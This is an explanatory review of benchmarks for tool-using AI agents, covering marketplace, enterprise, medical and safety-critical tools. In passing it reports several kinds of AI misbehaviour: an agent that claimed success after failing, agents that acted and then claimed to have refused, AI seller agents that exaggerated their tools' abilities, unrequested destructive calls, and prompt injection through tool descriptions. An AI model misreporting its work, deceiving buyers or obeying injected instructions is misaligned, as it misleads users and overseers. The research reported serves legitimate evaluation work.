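In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) searched the Apify store, a marketplace for data-collection tools, for "amazon" and "instagram" and took the ten most used tools for each, with at most one per vendor. For each platform, they picked 30 products or accounts and 12 facts about each, such as a product's bestseller rank or an account's follower count, which gave 360 questions. They ran every tool on every product or account and graded the results by fixed rules. They wrote the inputs by hand so that a badly formed call could not explain a failure.

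The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four of the ten could answer none. Four of the Instagram tools could each answer fewer than 10%. The weak tools weren't broken, and those for Amazon included a database of sellers' contact details and two collectors of customer reviews, which may work well for their own purposes. But all ten Amazon tools were described as Amazon data tools, and a filter like ToolBench's would keep any of them that responded quickly.

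Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, then chose a tool for each question from the descriptions alone. Neither ever chose a weak tool when given the vendors' own descriptions. Those descriptions were good enough, and on Amazon the average one listed only 0.4 facts that the tool usually failed to return.

The researchers next put an AI seller agent in charge of each description and gave it one instruction, to get its tool selected more often. The sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of 19 further rounds. With four of the five seller models, the exaggeration stayed mild. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Amazon description eventually listed 5.6 facts that its tool usually failed to return.

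| Condition | Amazon questions answered | Instagram questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Tool chosen at random | 28% | 35% |
| Vendors' own descriptions | 87–89% | 74–80% |
| Mild exaggeration | 83–94% | 75–93% |
| Severe exaggeration | 29–31% | 40% |
| Best possible choice | 98% | 94% |

(The ranges cover different buying agents and, for mild exaggeration, different seller models.)

Mildly exaggerated descriptions did little damage and often helped, because they listed more of what the good tools really returned. Severely exaggerated descriptions became so alike that the buyers took whichever tool came first for 61–79% of the questions. In one run, buyers chose the seller-contact database up to 53 times a round while its seller described it as a product tool, and they stopped choosing it whenever the seller returned to an accurate description.

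The buying agents and the tools were the same throughout, so an agent's score on such a test depends on the descriptions as well as on the agent. To reduce biased choice, Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model pick out the suitable tools, then having software choose among them at random. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, this lowered their combined measure of bias from 0.38 to 0.09. The method would not help much when descriptions are false, because a filter that relies on them will keep the weak tools too.

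Recovery is often easier in practice than in this experiment, where the buyers could not see vendors' names, usage counts or input definitions, and could not switch tools after an empty reply. The severe exaggeration also existed only in the simulation. For an existing catalogue, the row for the vendors' own descriptions is the better guide, and it is fairly reassuring. The severe case matters more for future benchmarks, as vendors let AI agents write their listings. In a shorter run, though, instructing the Gemini sellers in one added sentence to describe only what their tools returned kept the buyers' success at 94%.

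### Text addressed to the agent

An agent reads tool descriptions and outputs as text, alongside the user's request. A tool's publisher can therefore include instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them even though the user never asked for this. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) identified six suspicious tool descriptions in one public registry, mcp.so, including at least one containing an instruction for the model to take an extra step.

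Six cases in a large registry would hardly change an average score, but they make results on the affected tasks hard to interpret. If an agent obeys the stray instruction and never finishes the user's task, the benchmark counts this as a lack of ability, although the agent may be able to do the task with a clean tool. If it obeys and then finishes the task, a judge that reads only the final answer records a success. An agent that recognises and ignores the instruction gets no credit for doing so.

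A benchmark builder can remove injected instructions from the tools' descriptions and outputs to measure ability, or label them to measure resistance, recording separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed them. If the builder does neither, the results can't show whether an agent failed because it lacked ability or because it obeyed the instructions, and a high score is no evidence that an agent is safe to use with untrusted tools.

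Marketplace tools can also return unsuitable content, such as personal data. Two of the Instagram tools in *Toolflation* export lists of followers, and the researchers blanked out emails, phone numbers and addresses before storing any results. If an agent declined to pass on such details, ToolBench's rules would probably count the refusal as a failure, because the tool had supplied what the user asked for.

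### Is a messy catalogue more realistic?

Real tools have outdated descriptions and missing details, so a benchmark that corrected every fault would overstate how well agents perform in real use. That is a good reason to leave some bad descriptions in, but it doesn't justify counting false answers as correct, because a user who relies on a wrong exchange rate can lose money.

The flaws in a benchmark's tool descriptions also depend on where the tools come from. Vendors in a public marketplace compete for calls, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, and they publish many tools that do nearly the same thing. A company's payroll system usually has no rival inside the company, so its developers have no reason to exaggerate. Its documentation is more likely to be out of date or to use internal codes without explaining them. An agent that has learned to discount exaggerated claims may still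 fail when it meets those codes. Wang, Li and colleagues warn that their public sample may not represent companies' internal servers.

Tang, Bai and colleagues show that a benchmark can keep vendors' messy descriptions and still grade accurately. They removed only mentions of fees from the descriptions, and they ran each tool to learn what it could return. The 600 runs cost $8.94. Checking thousands of APIs would cost more, and someone would still have to write suitable inputs for each one, but a builder could at least audit a random sample and publish the share of faulty tools alongside the score.

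## Do results carry over to enterprise tools?

Results from marketplace benchmarks probably carry over only partly to enterprise tools. An agent that can read an unfamiliar tool description and write a valid call can use that skill inside a company too. Marketplace results are much weaker evidence of whether it can find the right customer record, track changes to that record and follow the company's rules. On benchmarks that simulate company software, the best current agents complete from about half to 84% of tasks.

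### A refund beside a weather lookup

An agent can get the weather in Houston by sending one GET request with the city's name. Anyone with an API key can send this request, and repeating it does no harm.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund one of two mugs because it arrived broken. The customer gives a name, but the shop's software needs an internal order number, so the agent has to look that up first. It may then find the similarly named tools refund_order, refund_payment, cancel_order and issue_credit, which affect the accounts differently. The right one may need a nested request body, in which some fields contain other fields. For this refund, the body might include a list of items, each with a product number, quantity and reason, and a payment record with an amount and currency.

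The agent's permissions also depend on the person it acts for. The software might accept a $60 refund from a manager and reject it from a junior support worker. If a colleague refunds the mug just after the agent has looked up the order, a refund from the agent would pay the customer twice. The shop may have an unwritten rule that broken goods need a photo, and its private documentation may use a status code such as "R7" without explaining it.

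Real systems have these properties too. Jira, a service management platform, has more than 900 API operations, according to *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs* (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that put a $15.50 purchase through twice in a simulated shop. The agent called the right tools in the right order, and its reply to the customer was fine. The mistake showed up only in the records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

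Some company tools are simple, and looking up an employee's remaining holiday may be as easy as looking up the weather. But most organisations' APIs are private, so researchers can seldom test agents on them and usually build imitations instead.

### What ToolLLaMA's tests showed

Qin and colleagues provided the original evidence for transfer by testing ToolLLaMA, the model they had trained on ToolBench, on tools outside its training data. The table shows pass rates with the tree search. In the first two columns, the agent received the APIs that ChatGPT had written each request for. In the last column, a separate search model, the retriever, picked five APIs from the catalogue for the agent.

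| Type of request | ChatGPT | ToolLLaMA | ToolLLaMA with retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, seen in training | 54.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| One new tool, familiar category | 65.0% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| One new tool, new category | 60.5% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| Several tools, familiar category | 75.0% | 77.0% | 81.5% |
| Several tools, new category | 71.5% | 77.0% | 68.5% |

When given the right APIs, ToolLLaMA did as well in new categories as in familiar ones. Qin and colleagues did not train ChatGPT on ToolBench, so its scores are a rough check on whether some parts of the test were easier than others. Those scores don't suggest that easier tasks in the new categories masked a large drop in ToolLLaMA's performance.

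The last column is less encouraging. On requests for several tools, ToolLLaMA's pass rate fell by 13 points in new categories. With about 200 tasks in each part, the standard error of the drop is a little over 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tasks may have been slightly harder, since ChatGPT also lost 3.5 points. Most of the remaining loss probably came from the retriever, which had learned from requests in the training categories. Even within one marketplace, the ability to find tools seems to have carried over less well than the ability to use them.

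New categories from the same marketplace are also a weak test of whether results carry over to enterprise tools. The requests still supplied every required parameter, so the agent never had to look up an order number from a customer's name.

The test on APIBench was further from ToolLLaMA's training data, because its tools come from other catalogues. ToolLLaMA nearly matched the specialist model Gorilla on the Hugging Face portion when both had the right documentation. It was further behind on TorchHub (85.9% against 93.0%) and TensorHub (88.6% against 94.2%). These are still good results for a model with no training on APIBench.

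But ToolLLaMA needed someone to give it the right page of documentation. When it relied on its own retriever, its accuracy was 16.8% on Hugging Face, 51.2% on TorchHub and 40.6% on TensorHub. Gorilla did about as badly with a simple keyword search. APIBench's tools load machine-learning models, which doesn't involve customer records or spending limits, so APIBench can't show whether an agent would handle the refund correctly.

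### Does it matter that an API is private?

A language model's training data may cover Slack's API, but it can't include the manual for a bank's internal payments system. If much of an agent's success on public tools comes from memorized API details, its score on them will overstate how well it does on private tools.

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built working copies of four office services, including the file-storage service Box, and tested nine models on them with and without documentation. Box had added functions for organising files into "hubs" in July 2025, too late for most of the models to have seen them in training. Documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on tasks that involved hubs and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. The two strongest models gained about 31 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the other Box tasks.

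Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to create a hub with an older Box feature called collections, failed, and reported success anyway. With documentation, it called the correct functions and finished the task. This suggests that a benchmark of well-known public APIs partly measures what a model remembers about them, and that good documentation can make up for some of what it doesn't remember.

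Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *EnterpriseSynth*, compared public and private APIs directly. Their method creates training examples from an API's specification without calling the API, since test calls to a company's live systems could change real data. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on 45 examples from GitHub, Stripe and Slack. They then tested whether it chose the right operation for requests to other APIs:

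| Test set | Cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public APIs | 48 | 18.8% | 39.6% |
| Private APIs | 30 | 23.3% | 40.0% |

Thimmaraju and colleagues call the match between 39.6% and 40.0% their strongest evidence that the model learned to use specifications instead of relying on familiarity with public APIs. There are too few cases to support this. The standard error of the difference is

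√(0.396 × 0.604 / 48 + 0.400 × 0.600 / 30) ≈ 11.4 points

so the results are compatible with the model being anywhere from about 22 points worse to 23 points better on private APIs.

The public figure also varies a great deal between training runs. The 48 public cases, which cover Zoom, DigitalOcean and Spotify, appear to be the same ones the researchers used in a separate experiment with five training runs. The average in that experiment was about 55%, roughly 16 points higher. Before training, the small model did no better on public APIs than on private ones, so it probably had little familiarity with public APIs to lose.

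The researchers wrote the five private API specifications themselves, for imaginary systems such as procurement and personnel records, with 28 operations in all. This ensured that no model had seen them, but real internal documentation is probably less tidy. In a separate evaluation, the right operation was chosen in 48.9% of cases, but only 21.3% of calls had both the right operation and the right arguments.

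### Private or just complicated?

Some evidence from private APIs suggests that an API's complexity matters more than whether it is private. In *APITestGenie*, Pereira, Lima and Faria (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo to write test programs for eight private APIs at a car company and two simple public ones. Writing tests differs from serving customers, but both require the model to understand the documentation and form correct calls.

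On the one simple private API, all 15 attempts produced a valid test. On the two public APIs, six of nine did. On the seven complex private APIs, which had more operations and more dependencies between them, 31 of 51 did (61%). The samples are small and GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but there is no sign here that being private alone made an API harder.

Agarwal and colleagues found something similar with two sets of business tools. One had 42 operations from Salesloft, a commercial sales platform, and the other had 86 from Kubernetes, open-source software for running applications across many computers. Agents chose the right Salesloft operation almost every time. Their average accuracy was about 10 points lower on Kubernetes, although anyone can read its code and documentation. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the larger number of tools. But Kubernetes also has nested request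 bodies and many operations with similar names, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

Next, they had a language model improve the tool descriptions, then improve the parameter descriptions, and finally add example values. Better tool descriptions raised the selection accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on Kubernetes by 2.9 points but lowered that of the much smaller Granite 8B by about 5 points, perhaps because it handled the extra text poorly. Parameter descriptions and examples generally reduced mistakes in the arguments. A company can therefore remove some of the difficulty of enterprise tools by improving their documentation, at least for larger models.

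### Hard questions without any business rules

Agents can score low on an enterprise benchmark for reasons other than permissions or business rules. They did badly on *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025), even though its more than 2,500 tools only read data.

They started from questions that people had written about 11 databases, each with a database query that gave the correct answer. They then created tools that could answer the same questions, which reverses ToolBench's order of work. There were three versions:

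| Version | Tools available per question | Calls needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| A few general tools, such as "filter" and "sort" | 7 | 2.7 |
| Separate tools for each condition and column | 49 | 2.9 |
| One dedicated web function per question | 125 | 1 |

The language models completed 7–47% of the tasks. When they worked as agents that could see each result before choosing the next call, completion rose to about 50%.

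To answer one question about magnet schools with the general tools, the agent has to pick the right column from a long list, filter the table by two conditions in turn, and retrieve a value. There are no permissions to handle, and nothing changes between calls. Choosing the exact tools and arguments was still hard enough that the models failed about half the time.

Elder and colleagues used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so current agents would probably do much better. The databases are also public, and the tools can only read data, not change it. The benchmark is therefore useful for measuring how well agents read and combine data, but it covers only the first part of the refund task, where the agent looks up the order.

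### Rules that the agent can't see

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite kind of difficulty in a practice version of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and equipment. This version has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. When someone edits a record, a workflow makes further changes, and the agent doesn't see the workflow's instructions.

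In one example, the agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is just high enough for both. The first assignment gives the employee more than three items, so a workflow lowers the employee's clearance by one level. This triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. Each call returns a success message, so the agent treats the task as complete.

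Gupta and colleagues gave four agents 50 long tasks, averaging 13 steps, with constraints such as this clearance rule. They ran the tasks with the tools' normal replies, then again with a log of every change to the database.

| Agent | Completed | Completed without breaking a constraint | Completed, with log | Completed without breaking a constraint, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
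| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With normal replies, the agents respected the constraints in about one in six of the tasks they completed. With the log, which let them see the changes, this rose to 44%, so missing information was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

The percentages are rough, since 2% is a single task. They also don't show how often hidden rules would come up in ordinary work, because experts designed the workflows to cause problems. A new employee would probably make some of the same mistakes but then learn from a colleague or from the complaints that followed, which an agent that starts each task afresh can't do.

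Gupta and colleagues attribute 73.5% of errors to models confusing readable names with the identifiers that the system requires, for instance by giving a username where it needs an internal number. These errors come from using the schema incorrectly, not from hidden rules, so even the skill of using a schema may carry over less well than the results from APIBench suggest.

Agents also struggle with rules they can read. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has to attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer a solution. Under the written policy, it must label an article "suggested" if it found the article by automated search. The agent searches, finds the right article and labels it "resolution". It also fails to send the email, because it doesn't follow the links from the case to the customer's contact record and address.

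This benchmark has 1,150 tasks and 512 tools. Adding irrelevant tools barely changed scores, but giving agents a plan written by a human expert raised them by 14–35 points. Malay and colleagues conclude that planning, not tool use, is the main bottleneck. That seems broadly right, but the plans also explain which policies apply and why the steps must happen in a certain order, so some of the gain may come from help with the rules. Either way, a benchmark that mainly tests whether agents pick the right tool would miss most of this difficulty.

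### Current models on company tasks

In the results Malay and colleagues published in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 14 models, with 37.4%. On a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5 is first with 51.1%, followed by two Gemini models at just over 50%. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the later benchmark is a separate implementation and supplies only the tools each task needs. Agents have probably improved, but the top model still fails almost half of the tasks.

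Scores are much higher on the benchmark by Banerjee and colleagues, which covers customer service, sales and other work in simulated business software. In their first full run, published in December 2026, 16 systems succeeded on 64–84% of 555 tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first and Claude Opus 5 second. An agent passes a task only if it satisfies every check, such as making the right calls and leaving protected records alone.

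The tasks seem shorter, since only 235 of the 555 list two or more required actions, while the expert solutions in EnterpriseOps-Gym average nine steps. The test system also shows the agent one group of related tools at a time. The 84% may be a better guide for a company whose support staff mostly make one simple change per request, while the 51% is more relevant to one that wants an agent to work across several departments.

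Rules lowered the scores here too. Of the 555 tasks, 165 forbid some action or protect certain records. The systems passed 66.8% of their attempts at these tasks, compared with 82.1% on the rest, though the restricted tasks may also have been harder in other ways. The systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of their attempts at the restricted tasks, so most failures came from not completing the permitted part of the job correctly. This is more encouraging than the result from ServiceNow's hidden workflows.

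All of these benchmarks use invented company data. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its 852 tasks from records of employees using agents at work, which avoids made-up requests. On a hand-checked subset of 120 tasks, the best combination, OpenAI's Codex software with GPT-5.5, scored 0.663 out of 1. The tasks involve reading files and producing documents as well as calling tools. The data are confidential, so outsiders can't rerun the test. The tasks also reflect the work of the employees who used those agents, which may differ from work at a bank or hospital.

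No published study seems to have measured how well scores on marketplace benchmarks predict scores on enterprise ones. The best agent scores 88% on MCP-Atlas and 51% on EnterpriseOps-Gym, but these figures can't be compared directly because the tasks, agents and grading all differ. A useful study would run the same dozen or more agents on both kinds of benchmark. If the rankings agreed, a company could use marketplace scores to draw up a shortlist, even if they greatly overstated how well the agents would do on the company's own tasks.

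The rankings may not agree closely even between kinds of company work. In the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, Muse Glimmer 30B came twelfth overall but first in customer support, where it passed 85 of 125 tasks. It led the next system by only three tasks, so chance could explain its first place. Still, a company choosing a support agent by overall rank would probably not have tried it.

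## Do results carry over to safety-critical tools?

Some mechanical skills, such as filling in a tool's parameters correctly, probably carry over in part. Marketplace benchmarks provide very little evidence about whether an agent will stop when a request has gone wrong, check before it deletes something, or avoid a rare but very damaging mistake. In tests that measure restraint directly, performance on ordinary tasks is a poor predictor of restraint.

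A tool is safety-critical if one wrong call can do serious harm. This can include tools that send payments, place medical orders, control industrial equipment or change access rights. Many write tools are not safety-critical, because their mistakes are easy to undo, such as adding a song to the wrong playlist. Stein cites incidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

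The harm from an error can depend on its direction. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the work of medical agents and graded their possible harm on four levels. A dose ten times too high is at the top level, which covers permanent harm and death. A dose ten times too low is one level down, which covers temporary harm that needs treatment. Clinicians have not reviewed these grades. A benchmark that records only pass or fail would count each error as one failed task.

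### When the agent with the higher score costs more

If an agent makes errors of type k with probability pₖ, and each costs cₖ, its expected loss per task is

L = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Suppose a company tries two agents on 1,000 supplier payments each. A payment that an agent hands back to staff costs $5 of their time, and one sent to the wrong account loses $2,000.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
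| Success rate | 90% | 96% |
| Payments handed back | 100 | 38 |
| Payments to the wrong account | 0 | 2 |
| Total loss | $500 | $4,190 |

Agent B has a higher success rate than Agent A but costs more than eight times as much. At the same 96% success rate, Agent B would be cheaper only if it sent fewer than one in about 6,650 payments to the wrong account. A trial of 1,000 payments is too small to establish an error rate that low.

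### The transfer in the abandoned branch

ToolBench's method works best when calls are harmless. If an agent abandons one branch of the tree search after a weather lookup and tries another, it wastes only a little time and money. But suppose the agent pays a $500 invoice, gets a confusing reply, abandons that branch and pays again through another tool. The search has returned to an earlier point in the conversation, but the first $500 is still gone. Because Qin and colleagues kept only the solution paths that passed, the stored example could show a single, correct payment.

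The scoring also encourages agents to keep trying. When ToolBench's judge compares two attempts, trying more potentially useful APIs counts in an agent's favour. Under the pass rules for solvable tasks, an agent that gives up after only a few calls fails. These rules make sense for searches, where a second source may have the answer that the first one lacked. With payments or medical orders, they could reward agents for continuing when they should stop. ToolBench does accept a refusal when all the tools are irrelevant or the request contains invalid information.

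Backtracking could still be useful with safety-critical tools if the agent searched in a disposable copy of the system and carried out only its final plan on the real one. The copy would have to be realistic, and a researcher who has only an API key from the marketplace can't make a realistic copy of somebody else's service.

### No severe errors in 765 tasks

Suppose an agent completes a test of 765 tasks without a severe error. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)⁷⁶⁵, assuming the tasks are independent. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

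p = 1 − 0.05^(1/765) ≈ 0.0039

The result is therefore compatible with a severe error rate of about 0.4%, or 39 errors in 10,000 tasks. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. If each error lost a $2,000 payment, 39 errors would cost $78,000.

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks, so the agent would need to complete about 30,000 tasks without a severe error to bring it down to one in 10,000. Limiting the loss from each error is often easier. A $200 cap on each transfer would keep the total loss from 39 wrong payments to at most $7,800, with no further testing.

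Even the 0.4% limit holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. An agent that only looks up exchange rates cannot send money to the wrong account. If only 100 of the 765 tasks involved a tool that could do serious harm, the limit for such tasks would be about 3%. A benchmark made entirely of lookups can't provide such a limit, however many tasks it has.

The grader must also detect severe errors. If it catches only half of them, a clean result is still consistent with a true severe-error rate of about 0.8%. Running the same 153 tasks five times wouldn't give 765 independent tests, because an agent that misunderstands a task once is likely to misunderstand it again.

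### Medical orders

Researchers can't test unproven agents on real patients, so they need simulations. An early example is ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024). *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes it as using a language model to imitate the tools and bring out risky actions. This avoids building each system, but the results depend on how realistic the imitation is.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated hospital records system with 100 patient profiles, using 300 tasks written by physicians. An agent reads records through GET requests and places orders through POST requests. It gets only one attempt at each task because a single wrong order can have serious consequences. The best model at the time completed 85.3% of the lookup tasks but only 54.0% of those that required an action.

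Scores have risen a great deal since then. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94.0% for its healthcare model and 93.7% for the best general-purpose model in its comparison. The test set-ups differ, so the exact gain is uncertain.

A score of 94% is weak evidence that an agent prescribes safely. Ghafouri points out that only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order. By the same calculation as before, an agent that gets all three right could still have a true error rate of 63%. Ghafouri also took 38 correct runs and deleted the laboratory check that had to come before the order, and MedAgentBench's grader accepted all 38. A doctor would probably consider it unsafe to place an order without checking the patient's potassium, even if the dose turned out to be right.

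MedAgentBench checks that each of the agent's orders has a readable format and returns a success message without carrying out the order. When Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, sent such orders to the actual record server, the server rejected those that the agent had addressed to the wrong place.

They also ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs. With Llama-3.1-8B at a setting that allows some randomness, 43 of the tasks led to at least one order, and the orders varied between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, the model placed an order in some runs and none in others. Yet in 22 of the 43, the benchmark recorded the same failure every time. This is a small model from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that a benchmark score can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes between runs.

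In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) carry out the orders and inspect the resulting records. They adapted 100 tasks from real consultations between doctors, and each takes 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models, completing 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28.0% on all three attempts.

GPT-5.5 and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, seldom reached a wrong conclusion. More often, they left out a detail such as a dose or a monitoring plan, or described the right order in their notes but didn't place it. A doctor could easily spot some of these omissions, but others might delay treatment. The success rate counts all failures equally, so a failure rate above half doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would endanger more than half of its patients. A hospital would need to know how many failures of each severity there were.

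Medical work is still difficult for newer models. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), which simulates online consultations, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 21.1% of cases overall at its highest effort setting. It scored 67.6% on tool use and 33.4% on clinical decisions. At a lower effort setting, it did worse on tool use (54.9%) but slightly better on clinical decisions (37.4%), so better tool use doesn't guarantee better decisions.

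### Knowing when to stop

A marketplace benchmark usually rewards the agent for finding a way to complete the task, but with a safety-critical tool, the right response is sometimes to do nothing and explain why.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks for simulated tools. One task in each pair is sound. The other differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or conflicting records. The agent passes the pair only if it acts on the sound task and refuses or asks for clarification on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

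The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks and 59.1% of the flawed ones. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

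Not every failure on a flawed task was harmful. In 17.8% of the runs, the agent didn't act but also didn't clearly refuse or ask, which is unhelpful but much less serious than a wrong transfer. In 19.7% it took the action, and in another 2.6% it took the action and then claimed to have refused. A company that weighted errors by the harm they cause would treat these outcomes very differently.

*World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) seems to point the other way. It uses a version of MedAgentBench in which half the tasks call for an action and half call for none. GPT-5.5 passed 93.3% of the no-action tasks and 77.3% of the others. This is probably because many of the medical tasks come with a rule, such as a laboratory value below which the patient needs potassium, so an agent can correctly order nothing by reading the value and applying the rule. In AgentAbstain, the agent has to notice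 a problem that nobody told it to look for. Agents may therefore be quite good at following a rule about when not to act, but much worse at recognising when not to act without one.

AgentAbstain found that, within each model, success on a sound task was almost unrelated to success on the flawed version of the same task, with an average correlation of −0.10. The models were also no more likely to abstain when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. Newer models may behave better, but that would need direct testing, because a higher score on ordinary tasks doesn't establish it.

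### Asking first and limiting side effects

Kovalenko and Redchych examined how the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard scores risky calls in its longer conversations. Its checker compares the final state of the simulated services with the correct one and tests for the expected results, so an agent could delete a file, recreate it and still pass. An agent that asks "Shall I delete this?" fails the turn because the simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers.

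They rescored the logged calls, also failing any conversation in which the agent made a destructive call that the user hadn't requested or repeated a write that should happen only once. "Destructive" here includes deleting or overwriting data, contacting other people, moving money and operating a simulated car's brakes. These are the results for the 200 basic conversations:

| Model | Official score | Score with the added rules | Unrequested destructive calls |
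|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |

The added rules put Claude Sonnet ahead of the former leader, but the ranking of the 11 open models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98), partly because an agent must pass the official test before it can pass the stricter one. Across all four categories of conversation, Claude Haiku made between 70 and 201 destructive calls, depending on whose judgement of "destructive" the researchers used.

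They then added a simulated user who could answer questions. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with every such call confirmed. This is less serious than it sounds, because the user had already asked for these actions, and most people would find it annoying to confirm every message they had just told an assistant to send. Requiring confirmation makes more sense for a large payment or a high drug dose, and a test of tools that can take such actions should state when the agent has to ask. Adding safety labels to the tools' descriptions, without telling the models to use them, made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested.

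### What could still carry over

Filling in parameters correctly matters with any tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, planted one wrong but valid-looking argument in an agent's first call to simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, and the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. An agent that learns on marketplace tools to copy names, dates and amounts accurately should make fewer such errors with other tools.

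Medical and financial tools use codes and units that a weather service doesn't. *Cura 1T* reports that its base model often identified the right medical action but left out a required field or used the wrong code, so the server rejected the order. Those errors are fairly safe because the server catches them. But a dose of 400 instead of 40 may go through, because it still fits the required format.

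As with enterprise tools, researchers would need to test the same agents on both kinds of tool. To isolate parameter filling, they would give the agent the right tool and match the two sets of calls for numbers, dates, identifiers and units. They would score each argument separately and record the size of every error. The skill carries over if the agents that fill in marketplace parameters most accurately also make the fewest serious dosing and payment errors. Researchers would still need to test refusal, confirmation and side effects separately, with enough risky calls to put a meaningful upper bound on the rate of severe errors.

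## Why are scores from different papers hard to compare?

Papers that name the same benchmark often use different tasks, tools, judges or scoring rules, and each of these can change a score by more than the gap between two agents. On ToolBench's tasks, for example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with the tree search has had four quite different success rates:

| Graded | Source of the tools' replies | Judge | Score |
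|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Live RapidAPI services | GPT-3.5 | 71.1% |
| February 2024 | Stored and imitated replies | GPT-4 Turbo (preview version) | 69.7% |
| May 2024 | Stored and imitated replies | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) | 58.5% |
| 2025 | Live RapidAPI services | GPT-4o | 18.5% |

Qin and colleagues published the first score. The next two come from *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a repaired version of the benchmark. The last comes from *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which regraded runs that ToolBench's makers had released. The first score covers 1,100 tasks, and the others cover 765 of them.

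### Passing without solving

ToolBench's judge grades the answer and classifies the request as solvable or unsolvable with the tools provided. An agent can pass an unsolvable request by refusing or giving up, but under Qin and colleagues' published rules, it fails if it falsely claims to have completed the request.

The software seems to have been more lenient. According to Guo and colleagues, it passed any answer to a task judged unsolvable, and it chose the result at random in many of the cases where the judge was unsure. Qin co-wrote both papers, so this account is probably accurate.

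In February 2024, Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 three times with each of two methods on 200 single-tool tasks. They call the simpler method chain of thought, but Qin and colleagues call the same step-by-step method ReACT.

| Run | Pass rate | Answers judged solved | Tasks judged unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, 1 | 33.0% | 19 | 23 |
| Step by step, 2 | 31.5% | 16 | 29 |
| Step by step, 3 | 37.5% | 20 | 40 |
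| Tree search, 1 | 50.5% | 17 | 68 |
| Tree search, 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 59 |
| Tree search, 3 | 55.0% | 22 | 54 |

In the first pair of runs, the tree search raised the pass rate by 17.5 points while solving two fewer tasks. Averaged over three runs, it solved slightly more tasks (19.7 against 18.3), but the pass rate rose by 16.7 points. The tree search also led to about 30 more unsolvable verdicts per run, which added nearly 15 points to the pass rate.

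The tasks were the same in all six runs, so the number of unsolvable ones should not have changed. Guo and colleagues attribute the change to an unreliable judge. But random mistakes would not explain why every tree-search run had more unsolvable verdicts than every step-by-step run. One possible reason is that a tree search leaves a longer record of failed calls, which could make a task look impossible.

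(The counts don't fully explain the pass rates. Even if every unsure case had passed, the first run could have reached only 62 of 200, or 31%. The judge votes several times on each attempt, which may account for the difference.)

The tree search still had a real advantage. When Guo and colleagues later fixed the set of solvable tasks in advance and used a stronger judge, GPT-3.5 scored 63.0% with the tree search and 46.6% without it.

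### How many APIs had stopped working?

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a test call for each of ToolBench's 16,464 APIs. Of these calls, 44.4% succeeded, 6.4% failed because the service refused access, and 49.2% failed for other reasons.

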